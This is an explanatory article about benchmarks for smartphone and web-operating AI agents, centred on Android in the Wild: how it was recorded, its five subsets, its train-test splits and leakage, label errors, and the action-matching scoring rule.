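# Benchmarks for AI agents that operate smartphones and websites: Android in the Wild and its successors

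## What a device-control benchmark consists of

A device-control agent is an AI system that carries out an instruction by operating a screen as a person would, with taps, swipes and typed text. A benchmark for such agents is a set of tasks plus a rule for scoring attempts at them. Agents that use the screen can operate nearly all apps, whereas apps do not generally offer a programming interface for other software to use. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) also describes a use for people who cannot handle a phone because of a disability or because they are driving or cooking. The field is now large. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets for websites, Android phones and desktop computers.

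### One episode

A task starts with an instruction, such as "Go to newegg.com, search for razer kraken, and select the first entry". Newegg is an online electronics shop and the Razer Kraken is a headset. The example comes from *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which trained and tested phone agents on shopping tasks like this one. The instruction gives a goal but leaves the agent to work out most of the steps. Some older datasets use commands like "click the button labelled Cancel", which specify the action, so the agent only has to find the button.

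An episode is one attempt at one instruction, and it needs a starting screen. Bai and colleagues start every episode at the phone's home screen. Rawles and colleagues recorded people doing such tasks and started each episode at a random screen, so that the recordings would also show how to get from an unrelated app to the right place.

At each step the agent receives an observation that captures only part of the phone's state. A screenshot, for example, shows the app in front but not what is running in the background. Sager and colleagues write the agent's choice as a<sub>t</sub> ~ π(· | o<sub>t</sub>, i), meaning that the agent's policy π produces an action a<sub>t</sub> given the instruction i and the observation o<sub>t</sub> at step t. In practice an agent also needs some memory of earlier screens, and Bai and colleagues supply the last two screenshots.

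Their agents can tap or slide at any point on the screen, type text, and press HOME, BACK or ENTER. Two numbers between 0 and 1 specify a tap's position as fractions of the screen's width and height. If nothing goes wrong, the headset task might take eight actions: tap the browser icon, tap the address bar, type "newegg.com", press ENTER, tap the shop's search field, type "razer kraken", press ENTER, and tap the first product. A pop-up advertisement or a login request adds more actions.

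The step limit is the largest number of actions an agent may take before the episode counts as failed. Bai and colleagues allow 20 for shopping tasks and 10 for general ones. The limit affects the score. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 75 everyday phone tasks with a limit of ten steps. One model, o4-mini, ran out of steps on seven tasks when given screenshots. The paper's category for such failures includes both agents repeating themselves without progress and agents on a correct but slow path.

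The last component is a way to decide whether the task succeeded, and the agent's own judgment is a poor basis for that decision. Bai and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4V, an early vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input and produces text), on a near-copy of the headset task with an Alienware computer as the product. The agent tapped the "x" that clears Google's search box, mistaking it for the search button. It then mistook Google's search box for Newegg's and continued as though it had reached the shop. Zhang and colleagues verified their agent's outcomes by hand because its self-checking module sometimes passed unfinished runs.

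### Recordings and live devices

Recorded, or offline, evaluation uses a task that a person has already done. The benchmark stores each screen together with the action the person took there. The agent receives a stored screen and proposes an action, and a program compares it with the stored action. The benchmark never runs the proposed action, so the next screen comes from the recording whatever the agent proposed.

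Comparing an agent's steps with a recording of a person doing the task takes few resources and is easy to repeat, so Rawles and colleagues adopted it "at the expense of accuracy". If the person typed Newegg's address and the agent instead searches for Newegg on Google, the agent's step counts as an error, even though both routes lead to the shop. The method also does not test whether agents recover from mistakes, as *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, allows for some alternative routes by merging several people's recordings of a task into a graph, with screens as nodes and actions as links. An agent succeeds if it reaches the final node by any route the recordings cover, but a route that nobody took still doesn't count.

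Live evaluation, or online evaluation, lets the agent act on a running device or website and judges what happens. A wrong tap has consequences, and the agent may notice and undo it, which makes the test much closer to what a user would care about. But live evaluation is slower and harder to repeat. In the fastest set-up that Zhang and colleagues tried, a step took 22.5 seconds on average, about half of it on the device side and the rest waiting for the model. *ElderBench* cites account states, changing content and login restrictions as reasons for building a recorded test set.

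Both kinds of testing rely on emulators, software that runs a complete Android phone on a computer. Researchers can reset an emulator, log every touch and run many copies at once. But emulators can't do everything a physical phone can. Li, He and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, had to discard instructions that involve the power button, and the people who made recordings for Rawles and colleagues could not complete the task "turn on flashlight". Those people also used a mouse and keyboard, so their gestures may differ from those made on a touchscreen.

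### Deciding whether the task succeeded

Benchmarks measure an agent's success by comparing its actions with a human's, inspecting screenshots, or running code that reads the device's state.

Benchmarks built on recordings score an agent by comparing its actions with the recorded ones. Li and colleagues introduced the two scores that later work kept. The partial match score is the share of an episode's steps on which the agent's action matches the recorded one, and the complete match score is the share of episodes in which every step matches. Their own model reached 89.21% partial match but only 70.59% complete match, since one mismatched step fails the whole episode. This comparison needs neither a running phone nor anyone to judge the result, but it measures how closely the agent follows one person's way of doing the task.

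After a live run, a person or a judge model can review the screenshots. A judge model is a vision-language model that decides from screenshots whether a task was completed. For the headset task, it would look for a Razer Kraken product page on newegg.com. Bai and colleagues use a judge model because one model can evaluate very different tasks without new code for each. But judge models make mistakes, and screenshots don't show everything needed to evaluate some tasks. For example, a screenshot of the product page alone does not show that the product was first in the list.

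A state check is code that reads files, databases or settings. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes this method in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs on an emulator. If the task is to save a contact, the code looks for the contact in the phone's database. The result is exact and repeatable, provided someone has written a correct check for that task and the code can access the data. Researchers can't access Newegg's data or control the order of its search results. *AmbiBench* (2026) likewise distinguishes simple local apps, where verification is feasible, from live web content, where feeds and advertisements make the right end state hard to define.

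A benchmark can also combine these methods. *MemU-Bench* (2026) checks fixed fields, such as timestamps, by reading the app's database, and uses a language model to check only free text, such as the wording of a message.

### Screenshots and element trees

An agent can work from text instead of a screenshot. Phones and browsers keep a record of the interface as a tree of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, which gives each one's type, position, text and whether it responds to a tap. On Android this is the view hierarchy or the closely related accessibility tree, which exists for screen readers. The equivalent for web pages is the DOM (Document Object Model), and *MobiBench* (2025) treats the Android tree as the DOM's counterpart.

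With a tree, the agent reads that element 12 is a text field containing the word "Search", and answers "tap element 12". With only a screenshot, it has to recognise a magnifying glass, know that the symbol means search, and produce coordinates that land on it. Agents that work from images often struggle to produce the right coordinates, according to *A11y-Compressor* (2026). Sager and colleagues cite an agent that used both text and pixels, whose performance on a set of toy web pages fell by 75% without the text.

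Real apps, however, often lack the clean trees of toy pages. Rawles and colleagues note that only apps registered as accessibility tools may read Android's view hierarchy, and that it omits web pages embedded in apps and anything an app draws directly as pixels. Labels are often missing too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted elements that show no text of their own and so would normally need a written description. The description was missing for about 43% of them in AndroidControl, a set of phone recordings from 2024, and for 82% in Rico, a collection of app screens from 2017. These figures are upper bounds, since some of the elements are decorative images that need no description.

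Acting through elements also limits what an agent can do. Rawles and colleagues tested a language-model agent that could tap only on text and icons that software had detected in the screenshot. In 33% of the episodes in their standard test, the human had tapped somewhere else at least once, so the agent could not match those episodes perfectly. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) reports the same limit on the web, where many toy tasks require clicks or drags that do not correspond to any page element.

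Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, testing agents on the same 75 tasks with tree text alone and with a screenshot added. With the screenshot, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 26.7% to 32.0% and o4-mini's from 29.3% to 33.3%, at roughly 25 times the cost in model fees. These gains are only four and three tasks, too few to support a firm conclusion. The more informative result is that about 30% of the tasks in every condition failed early because the agent could not retrieve the app's tree. Adding a screenshot did not prevent these failures, since the agent still needed the tree to act. The experiment had no screenshot-only agent, so it shows how often depending on the tree leads to failure but not how well an agent would do without it.

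A screenshot-only agent is harder to build, but it can in principle work wherever a person can. Sager and colleagues recommend this approach for general-purpose agents. However, screenshots may expose private messages to the company that runs the model. *PriMobiBench* (2026) finds that most phone agents now take screenshots as their main input, though some strong ones also read the tree. It lists MobileUse-v2, a screenshot-only agent, at 75.0% on AndroidWorld and mobile-use, which also reads the tree, at 84.5%. The two run on different models, so the gap is weak evidence about which input is better. *Coati* (2026) describes a phone agent that reads the tree where it is well labelled and uses the screenshot for games, drawn graphics and unlabelled web content.

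### From MiniWoB++ to Android in the Wild

Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) introduced MiniWoB++, a set of toy web pages that extends the earlier MiniWoB, in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. Each page measures 160 by 210 pixels and holds one small task, such as ticking the right checkboxes or forwarding an email. Their agent could click an element in the page's DOM tree or type a string copied from the instruction, and code scored each attempt at the end as +1 for success or −1 for failure. Of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks, they kept the 40 that could be solved with those two actions.

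PixelHelp, from Li and colleagues in 2020, moved to real phone software. It pairs 187 instructions from Google's Pixel phone help pages with the actions people took when following them on an emulator. The instructions spell out the steps ("Tap Network & internet. Click Wi-Fi."), so an agent has little to plan.

*A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility* (Burns, Arsan and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoTIF, a dataset of requests that people wrote for 125 Android apps. Other people attempted the requests on physical phones through a website. Some requests were impossible, such as one to clear Spotify's search history in the settings, which only had a button to delete the cache. Android in the Wild similarly includes an action for declaring a task impossible.

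Rawles and colleagues compare their dataset with these predecessors as follows.

| Dataset | Platform | Human demonstrations | Apps or websites | Average steps | Record of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | Synthetic web pages | 17,971 | 100 | 2.3 | Tree and screenshot |
| PixelHelp | Android apps | 187 | 4 | 4.2 | Tree and screenshot |
| MoTIF | Android apps | 4,707 | 125 | 4.5 | Tree and screenshot |
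| Android in the Wild | Android apps and websites | 715,142 | 357+ | 6.5 | Screenshot |

Rawles and colleagues describe all 4,707 MoTIF demonstrations as feasible tasks, but Burns and colleagues count 3,337 feasible ones and 1,370 in which the person found the request impossible, unclear or premature. The average length is also uncertain, since Rawles and colleagues give 4.5 steps in their table and 6.5 in their prose. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison much, since Android in the Wild is about 150 times the size of MoTIF. Android in the Wild is also the only one of the four datasets without an element tree. Instead, it stores the text and icons that recognition software found in each screenshot.

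Papers use "in the wild" in two senses. Rawles and colleagues use it for recordings of real apps and websites rather than toy pages, and an agent scored on those recordings never interacts with the apps or sites themselves. Bai and colleagues use it in their subtitle for agents that act on live websites, pop-ups included, and they took their instructions from Android in the Wild. A percentage reported "on Android in the Wild" can therefore be either the rate at which an agent's actions match stored human actions or its success rate on running emulators.

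## How Android in the Wild was recorded, and what its five subsets contain

Paid contractors, whom Rawles and colleagues call raters, recorded Android in the Wild on emulated phones. The emulators ran Android 10 to 13 and imitated eight types of device, nearly all Pixel phones, with different screen sizes.

### From a mouse click to a stored action

The researchers wrote some of the instructions themselves, generated others with a language model, and took a few from PixelHelp, an earlier dataset built on Google's help pages. Raters read a detailed guide, watched a video tutorial and made test recordings before receiving randomly assigned instructions. The researchers checked only some of the finished recordings by hand, so label errors could remain, and later audits found some.

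Raters used a mouse to control an emulated phone shown on a desktop computer. Pressing the mouse button counted as touching the screen, and releasing it counted as lifting the finger. Home, Back and Enter had their own buttons. Raters had to type into a dedicated text field instead of using the phone's keyboard, so entering "razer kraken" is a single action rather than twelve taps.

The system sampled the screen and the mouse ten times a second. Afterwards the researchers reduced each gesture to a touch point (x₁, y₁), where the finger came down, and a lift point (x₂, y₂), where it left the screen, with positions as fractions of the screen. A gesture counts as a tap if

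√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) ≤ 0.04

and otherwise as a scroll or drag. Two points are enough to describe moving a slider or swiping through a row of pictures. But the format has no field for how long the finger stayed down, so a long press looks like a tap, and it cannot represent a pinch with two fingers.

Each stored step pairs a screenshot with one of seven actions: a gesture, typed text, Back, Home, Enter, "task complete" or "task impossible". The last two end the episode. Raters chose "impossible" for requests such as "show my starred emails" on a phone without an internet connection. They also chose "complete" if the phone was already in the requested state, for example if the instruction was to turn wifi off and it was already off. Because the ending counts as an action, an agent that does everything else right but doesn't declare the task complete still misses a step.

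Raters started from a random screen and imagined that a friend had asked them to do the task on the friend's phone. Their guidelines told them to avoid unrelated taps and unnecessary scrolling, so the recordings show fairly direct routes, with few examples of someone making a mistake and recovering. By contrast, Chai, Huang and colleagues (2024) let people make mistakes in the Android recordings for *AMEX*, which produced more uses of the Back button. They did so because they had noticed that agents trained on existing datasets had trouble returning to earlier pages.

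The data also reflects the raters' habits. According to Chai and colleagues, people recording Android in the Wild tended to search for an app by name, while those recording AMEX looked for it in the app library. An agent trained only on AMEX matched 56.2% of the actions in Android in the Wild, while the same model trained on Android in the Wild matched 76.3%. Part of that gap comes from AMEX's newer app versions, so the gap does not measure the effect of habits alone.

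### How labelling produced the Single subset

Four of the five subsets contain whole tasks recorded in this way. The fifth, Single, contains short excerpts. Raters watched earlier recordings, picked out at least three stretches of about two to five screens in each, and wrote an instruction describing what each stretch achieved. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling because the instruction is written after the action.

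Excerpts from longer recordings provide the starting screens that some instructions need. A rater can follow "go to next week", for example, only if the calendar is already open in its week view. The guidelines banned words such as "click", "tap" and "select" because software can easily generate such commands. A rater would write "disable airplane mode" instead of "tap airplane mode".

Most of Single comes from shopping episodes, with instructions like "clear items from cart". Only 560 of its episodes come from Google apps and other websites. Single adds new instructions but hardly any new screens, so Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SpiritSight Agent*, left it out when they built training data from Android in the Wild.

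### Length and repetition in the five subsets

The counts below come from Rawles and colleagues, and the last two columns follow from dividing them.

| Subset | Episodes | Screens | Distinct instructions | Screens per episode | Episodes per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleApps | 625,542 | 4,903,601 | 306 | 7.8 | 2,044 |
| Install | 25,760 | 250,058 | 688 | 9.7 | 37 |
| Web Shopping | 28,061 | 365,253 | 13,473 | 13.0 | 2.1 |
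| General | 9,476 | 85,413 | 545 | 9.0 | 17 |
| Single | 26,303 | 85,668 | 15,366 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Total | 715,142 | 5,689,993 | 30,378 | 8.0 | 24 |

GoogleApps covers Gmail, Calendar, Photos, Settings and similar apps, with tasks like "show my schedule for next week in Google Calendar". Install covers installing, removing and logging in to 88 apps from the Google Play store. One instruction is to open the DuckDuckGo browser, installing it if it is missing, and enter a given user name and password. Web Shopping involves searching for products, filling and emptying carts, and going to checkout. General mixes questions, such as what a two-bedroom apartment costs to rent in San Francisco, with tasks in third-party apps and websites, such as playing a new Taylor Swift video on YouTube.

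Each screen comes with one action, so screens per episode are a reasonable measure of task length. (The overall figure of 8.0 is higher than the average of 6.5 steps that Rawles and colleagues report, and they do not explain the difference.) A Web Shopping task takes about 13 actions and a General task about 9, and length alone would make Web Shopping clearly harder. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps, would complete a nine-step task 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time and a thirteen-step task 0.95¹³ ≈ 51% of the time.

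Single steps in General seem to be harder, though. The best agent that Rawles and colleagues trained had a partial match score of 63.7 on General and 68.5 on Web Shopping. General's small number of training episodes can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4V, which had no training on these recordings, also scored lower on General (41.7, against 45.7 on Web Shopping) in a comparison compiled in the *SeeClick* paper (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The scoring may explain part of it. An agent can find the answer to a question in many ways, and Chai and colleagues show an episode for "What is the capital of Spain" in which the agent and the rater tapped different things and both were right.

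The subsets differ in how often they repeat the same instruction. GoogleApps makes up 87% of all episodes but has only 306 instructions, so an 80% training split contains an average of more than 1,600 human attempts at each one. Scores on such a subset depend heavily on whether the test set repeats those instructions. General has far fewer episodes overall but still repeats its instructions often, with an average of 17 episodes for each.

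The instructions in Web Shopping follow templates, so the subset is more repetitive than its two episodes per instruction suggest. In *Android in the Zoo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) counted six templates for Amazon alone, which account for 507 instructions and 701 episodes. One is "add something to the cart on amazon", with 80 different products in place of "something". Another asks the agent to clear the cart, search for a product, select the first entry, add it to the cart and check out. The same patterns recur for Best Buy, eBay, Costco and Walmart, so an agent that has learned one of these procedures mainly has to change the product name and the shop.

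Because the subsets differ in size, a score pooled over all episodes would mostly measure performance on GoogleApps. Rawles and colleagues therefore evaluate each subset separately and average the results with equal weight, so General makes up a fifth of the overall score despite having only 1.3% of the episodes.

### The standard split and the four harder ones

For the standard split, Rawles and colleagues randomly divided each subset's episodes into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They also designed four splits that leave something out of training to measure how well an agent handles unfamiliar cases.

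The Android version split uses recordings from Android 10, 11 and 12 for training and Android 13 for testing. The test instructions may be familiar to the agent, but some buttons and menus differ from those in training.

The subject and verb splits test agents on new wording. A language model replaced parts of each instruction with placeholders, and all instructions with the same template went into the same part of the data. In the subject split, "add jbl flip 4 to the cart on bestbuy" becomes "add {subject1} to the cart on {subject2}". The split's name is a little misleading, because the product and the shop may appear in the training data, while the sentence pattern does not. In the verb split, "open the shopping cart" and "view the shopping cart" share a template because only the verb differs.

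The subject split is stricter than the verb split. The 30,378 instructions fall into 6,111 subject templates, or about five instructions each, but 22,122 verb templates, or about 1.4 each. The verb split is therefore close to a simple split by instruction, and an agent can train on adding a Razer headset to a cart and then be tested on adding a JBL speaker.

The domain split holds out whole websites and apps. For Web Shopping and General, the researchers assigned websites to the training, validation or test set. For Install, they assigned apps and used only tasks that require interaction with the installed app.

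BC-history was the strongest agent on all these splits in 2023. It was a small neural network trained by behavioural cloning (BC), which means learning to imitate recorded actions. It received the text and icons detected on the current screen, along with the two previous screens and actions. Its partial match scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Subset | Standard | Android version | Subject | Verb | Domain |
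|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleApps | 75.7 | 63.4 | 48.4 | 57.4 | – |
| Install | 77.5 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 66.9 |
| Web Shopping | 68.5 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 49.6 |
| General | 63.7 | 52.5 | 65.4 | 64.1 | – |
| Single | 80.3 | 77.0 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 62.6 |
| Average | 73.1 | 63.2 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 59.7 |

The average dropped most on new websites and apps, from 73.1 to 59.7. However, 59.7 covers only three subsets (Install, Web Shopping and Single), which average 75.4 on the standard split, so the drop on the same subsets is about 16 points, not 13. The results also conflict with the paper's description of the split, which includes General and excludes Single. Web Shopping fell by almost 19 points when the shops were new.

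A new Android version lowered the score by 11 to 12 points in each of the four subsets that contain whole tasks. This large drop suggests that an agent trained on old recordings will do worse as phones change.

New wording lowered the GoogleApps score by 27 points on the subject split but barely changed the scores for General, Web Shopping and Install. Rawles and colleagues explain that the tasks in GoogleApps are few and distinct, so a new template usually means a new task. GoogleApps also has many recordings of each instruction, which makes its standard test easy. In Web Shopping, an unfamiliar instruction still describes a familiar procedure. Small increases, such as General's from 63.7 to 65.4, mean little because each split has different test episodes.

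The main comparison for BC-history was PaLM 2, a Google language model that received a text description of the screen. With five worked examples in its prompt, it scored 39.6 on the standard split and between 29.5 and 44.4 on the others. The researchers ran it on only 288 episodes per split, so each score has a margin of error of about six points. Because PaLM 2 was not trained on the recordings and had only the five examples, withholding data from the training set made little difference to what it had seen. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about which kind of novelty is hardest.

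### The same instruction in training and test

The standard split assigns episodes at random, regardless of their instructions. If ten raters recorded the same task, about eight of the recordings go into the training set and one into the test set, so the agent is tested on an instruction it has already seen carried out about eight times.

The extent of this leakage depends on how many episodes share each instruction. For a test episode whose instruction has n episodes in total, the chance that none of the others is in the training set is about 0.2ⁿ⁻¹. With n = 2, which is typical of Web Shopping, the chance is 20%, so four out of five such test episodes share their instruction with a training episode. With n = 17, the average for General, it is less than one in a hundred billion. In practice, nearly every General test instruction also appears in training, except for any that raters recorded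 only once or twice.

Single adds another route for leakage because its episodes are excerpts from other recordings and the researchers split each subset separately. The procedure they describe does not prevent an excerpt in Single's test set from coming from a Web Shopping episode in the training set. An agent trained on all subsets could then be tested on screens and recorded actions from its training data, paired with a different instruction.

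Cheng and colleagues responded by splitting the data by instruction. They took all 545 instructions from General, all 688 from Install and all 306 from GoogleApps, plus 700 chosen at random from each of Single and Web Shopping. They kept one episode for each instruction and used 80% of the episodes for training and the rest for testing, so no instruction appears in both sets. They reported their agent's results on both the original split and the new one.

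| Subset | Original split | Split by instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.6 | 54.0 | −13.6 |
| Install | 79.6 | 66.4 | −13.2 |
| GoogleApps | 75.9 | 54.9 | −21.0 |
| Single | 84.6 | 63.5 | −21.1 |
| Web Shopping | 73.1 | 57.6 | −15.5 |
| Average | 76.2 | 59.3 | −16.9 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the higher scores on the original split to severe overfitting, in which agents learn the particular recordings instead of the general skill. They note that three quite different agents scored 74.3, 76.2 and 76.9 on that split, and they doubt that better designs or larger models would raise scores much.

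The drop of 17 points overstates the effect of leakage, because the training set also shrank. The new split has about 2,350 training episodes, compared with more than 570,000 in the original. BC-history's results on the subject split help separate the two causes, because that split removes repeated instructions but keeps a large training set. BC-history's score fell sharply on GoogleApps but did not fall on General or Web Shopping. This suggests that leakage explains much of SeeClick's loss on GoogleApps, and that the smaller training set explains much of its loss on General and Web Shopping. The evidence is not conclusive, because SeeClick is far larger than BC-history and may memorise more.

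The new split leaves only 109 test episodes for General and 140 for Web Shopping. It also removes repeated instructions but not repeated templates, so an agent can still train on adding one product to an Amazon cart and be tested on adding another. Cheng and colleagues drew 500 validation episodes, 100 per subset, from the original data. In General, Install and GoogleApps, every instruction was already in the training or test part, so the validation episodes for these subsets must repeat some of those instructions. If they repeat test instructions, tuning an agent on the validation set indirectly tunes it for the test.

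The fair comparison for SeeClick's score of 59.3 is with the 54.3 scored by Qwen-VL, the general model from which Cheng and colleagues built SeeClick, because they trained both on the same new split. They also list 39.6 for PaLM 2, but that figure comes from the standard split.

### Wrong and noisy labels

Raters sometimes recorded actions that didn't carry out the instruction. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found 15 episodes for an instruction to check the Spotify app's settings, and in 13 of them the rater never opened Spotify. An agent trained on these faulty episodes learns the mistake, and an agent tested on them loses points for doing the task properly.

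To build a cleaner dataset, Zhang, Wu and colleagues sampled 7,180 episodes covering 3,461 instructions. They took up to three episodes per instruction from General and Install and up to five from GoogleApps. For Web Shopping they balanced the sample across shops and products, and for Single they grouped similar instructions before sampling. Ten annotators then checked whether each episode carried out its instruction and accepted 5,147 (72%).

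The remaining 28% shows that failed recordings are common across the different instructions. It is not an error rate for the whole of Android in the Wild, because GoogleApps makes up most of the full dataset but contributed at most 1,530 episodes, about a fifth, to the sample.

The Android in the Zoo dataset (AITZ) keeps one accepted episode per instruction, for a total of 2,504 episodes and 18,643 screens. It adds written descriptions of each screen, the reasoning behind each action and the action's result. GPT-4V drafted these descriptions and people corrected them. General episodes in AITZ have about 7.5 screens and Web Shopping episodes about 13.3, so Web Shopping episodes are still longer after the cleaning.

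Chai and colleagues audited individual steps in a 5% sample of the test data. They separated the episodes on which their own agent had scored poorly from the rest, then asked people to judge both the recorded actions and the agent's. People judged 93.4% of the recorded actions correct in the other episodes, but only 81.3% in the low-scoring ones (88.2% for General and 75.6% for Web Shopping). In those low-scoring episodes, they judged 86.4% of the agent's actions correct, even though only about 66% matched the recordings.

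Episodes where the agent disagreed with the recording are more likely to be bad recordings, so the 81.3% figure applies to the worst part of the data. But the 93.4% figure is somewhat too high, because the annotators had first removed repeated and redundant screens. Such screens are one of the two kinds of error that Chai and colleagues illustrate, using an eBay task whose recording repeats useless screens and actions. The other is a rater declaring a task complete when it isn't.

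Huang and colleagues arrived at a much higher estimate. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each recorded action was reasonable, given the instruction and the screens before and after the action. It accepted 0.63 million of 1.48 million steps. Two people reviewed 100 accepted and 100 rejected steps and agreed with 93.7% of the acceptances and 76.3% of the rejections. Applying those rates to all the steps implies that nearly half were faulty.

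That estimate is probably too high. The two reviewers could see GPT-4o's verdicts, which may have influenced them, and "unreasonable" can include steps that are merely unnecessary. The audit by Chai and colleagues is better evidence about wrong actions in the test data, because people judged the actions directly. Its result is also compatible with AITZ's annotators rejecting 28% of episodes, since one wrong step can invalidate an eight-screen episode.

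A good action can also be marked wrong when the label is correct, and cleaning the labels does not fix this. *CogAgent* (2023) reports a manual check of cases where its agent's action differed from the recorded one. In 42% of them, the agent had found a valid alternative, such as using Google's app instead of the search bar on the home screen.

Live tests that take only the instructions from the dataset are not affected by wrong recorded actions. Bai and colleagues use the General and Web Shopping subsets this way. Impossible or ambiguous instructions are still a problem, both in live tests and in tests against the recordings.

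### Which splits later papers use

Early follow-up work split the data randomly by episode. *You Only Look at Screens* (2023), which introduced the agent Auto-UI, split each subset 80/10/10 this way. Auto-UI averaged 74.3 on the original data. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues retrained the smaller version of Auto-UI on AITZ, it matched 34.5% of the test actions. The AITZ test was cleaner and had no repeated instructions, but the agent also had only 1,998 training episodes, so the difference can't be attributed to leakage alone.

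AITZ has its own split of 1,998 training and 506 test episodes. The test set contains 156 episodes from General, 140 from Web Shopping, 134 from Install and 76 from GoogleApps. All episodes from Single are in the training set because their tasks are so short. Each instruction occurs only once, so no test instruction exactly repeats a training instruction, but shopping templates can still occur in both sets.

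Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this split in *MAGNET* to test an agent that stores examples of icons and procedures. They fill its memory from the AITZ training set and treat the test set as "in-distribution", meaning that it resembles the training data. They made additional test sets with new apps or new templates for two other datasets, but not for AITZ. The best agent in their comparison, a model trained specifically for operating screens, reached 66.6% on AITZ, and their own agent reached 52.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call this measure "success rate", but on AITZ it is the share of steps predicted correctly, not the share of tasks completed.

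Other recent papers select their own episodes. *MobileA3gent* (2025) describes taking 1,000 training and 100 test episodes from each subset and leaving out taps that do not land on any known element. An agent trained on the human-written instructions in that sample averaged 46.3%. This score cannot be compared directly with SeeClick's 59.3%, because the test episodes and the rule for excluding steps differ.

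Some work now uses the recordings only for training. Huang and colleagues trained an agent on their filtered steps and tested it on six other benchmarks. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) started with 18,995 samples from GoogleApps and kept 10,048 after removing duplicates and poor-quality pages. It also used AITZ. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote new descriptions for all the samples it kept.

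## Scoring a recorded episode by matching actions

Two people almost never tap exactly the same pixel, so comparing an agent's actions with a rater's requires some tolerance. Rawles and colleagues released a matching rule with Android in the Wild, and later benchmarks kept parts of it and tightened others.

### The 2023 rule

Two actions can match only if they have the same type. Pressing Back matches only pressing Back, and a tap never matches a scroll. Two taps match if at least one of these conditions holds:

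- The two points are within 14% of the screen of each other.
- Both points are inside the same detected text or icon box, after the program has enlarged the box to 240% of its size.

Two scrolls match if they run along the same axis, vertical or horizontal.

The code settles some details that this description leaves open. In *action matching*, an adapted copy of Google's code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, each axis runs from 0 to 1 and the first condition is

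√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) ≤ 0.14

Phones are taller than they are wide, so the tolerance is larger vertically. On a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, the agent's tap can be 151 pixels off sideways or 336 off vertically. Boxes grow to 2.4 times their width and height, which makes their area almost six times as large. Two taps on opposite sides of an icon can therefore match even if both miss it.

The code is even looser about text and scrolling. For typed text, the comparison function checks only that both actions are typing and doesn't take the text as an input, so typing "razer mouse" matches typing "razer kraken". For scrolls, it checks which axis has the larger movement but ignores the direction, so scrolling up matches scrolling down. A comment in the code defines two actions as the same if they "would result in a similar screen state", but neither pair meets that standard.

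### A nine-step example

The headset task from the first section takes nine actions, including the final one that declares it complete. The table shows an invented attempt at the task, with positions given as fractions of the screen's width from the left and its height from the top.

| Step | Rater's action | Agent's action | Distance | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tap browser icon (0.62, 0.88) | Tap browser icon (0.60, 0.90) | 0.03 | Yes |
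| 2 | Tap address bar (0.45, 0.07) | Tap address bar (0.50, 0.07) | 0.05 | Yes |
| 3 | Type "newegg.com" | Type "newegg.com" | – | Yes |
| 4 | Press Enter | Tap the suggestion "newegg.com" (0.40, 0.14) | – | No |
| 5 | Tap search button (0.78, 0.15) | Tap cart button (0.90, 0.15) | 0.12 | Yes |
| 6 | Type "razer kraken" | Type "razer mouse" | – | Yes |
| 7 | Press Enter | Press Enter | – | Yes |
| 8 | Tap first product (0.50, 0.40) | Tap first product (0.46, 0.43) | 0.05 | Yes |
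| 9 | Task complete | Task complete | – | Yes |

Eight of the nine steps match, so the partial match score is 8/9, or 89%, and the episode is not a complete match.

Tapping the suggestion is the only step scored as wrong, but it was fine because it opens Newegg just as pressing Enter does. Two real mistakes are scored as correct. The agent tapped the cart button instead of the neighbouring search button, and then typed the wrong product. On a live phone, the first mistake would have opened an empty cart, but the next recorded screen showed the search field open anyway, so the agent carried on. If the agent had pressed Enter at step 4, the episode would have been scored as a complete match despite both mistakes.

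Papers also differ in how they average over episodes. Android in the Wild averages the episodes' partial scores, whereas many later papers pool the steps from all episodes and report the share that match, often called step accuracy. If an agent matches eight of nine steps in one episode and one of three in another, the average partial score is 61%, but the step accuracy is 9/12, or 75%.

### How errors compound

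In the previous section's calculation, which assumed independent steps, an agent with 95% accuracy per step would complete 63% of nine-step tasks and 51% of thirteen-step tasks. At 90% per step, those figures fall to 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% and 0.9¹³ ≈ 25%.

On PixelHelp, where tasks average 4.2 steps, the 2020 model scored 89.21% on partial match and 70.59% on complete match. If errors were independent, complete match would be only about 62%. One likely reason for the difference is that errors cluster in hard episodes, so more of the other episodes have none.

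Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, directly measured the effect of episode length on AndroidControl, a newer set of phone recordings. They fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a small Google language model, on these recordings. Its step accuracy was about the same for short and long episodes, but the share of episodes with every step correct fell from 21.3% at five steps to 7.6% at six. Step accuracy at those lengths was 64–71%, so if steps succeeded independently, the model would get every step right in 11–18% of five-step episodes and 7–13% of six-step ones. These estimates are roughly right, but an extra step should reduce the success rate by only about a third. It fell by almost two thirds, so the six-step tasks were probably harder in other ways too.

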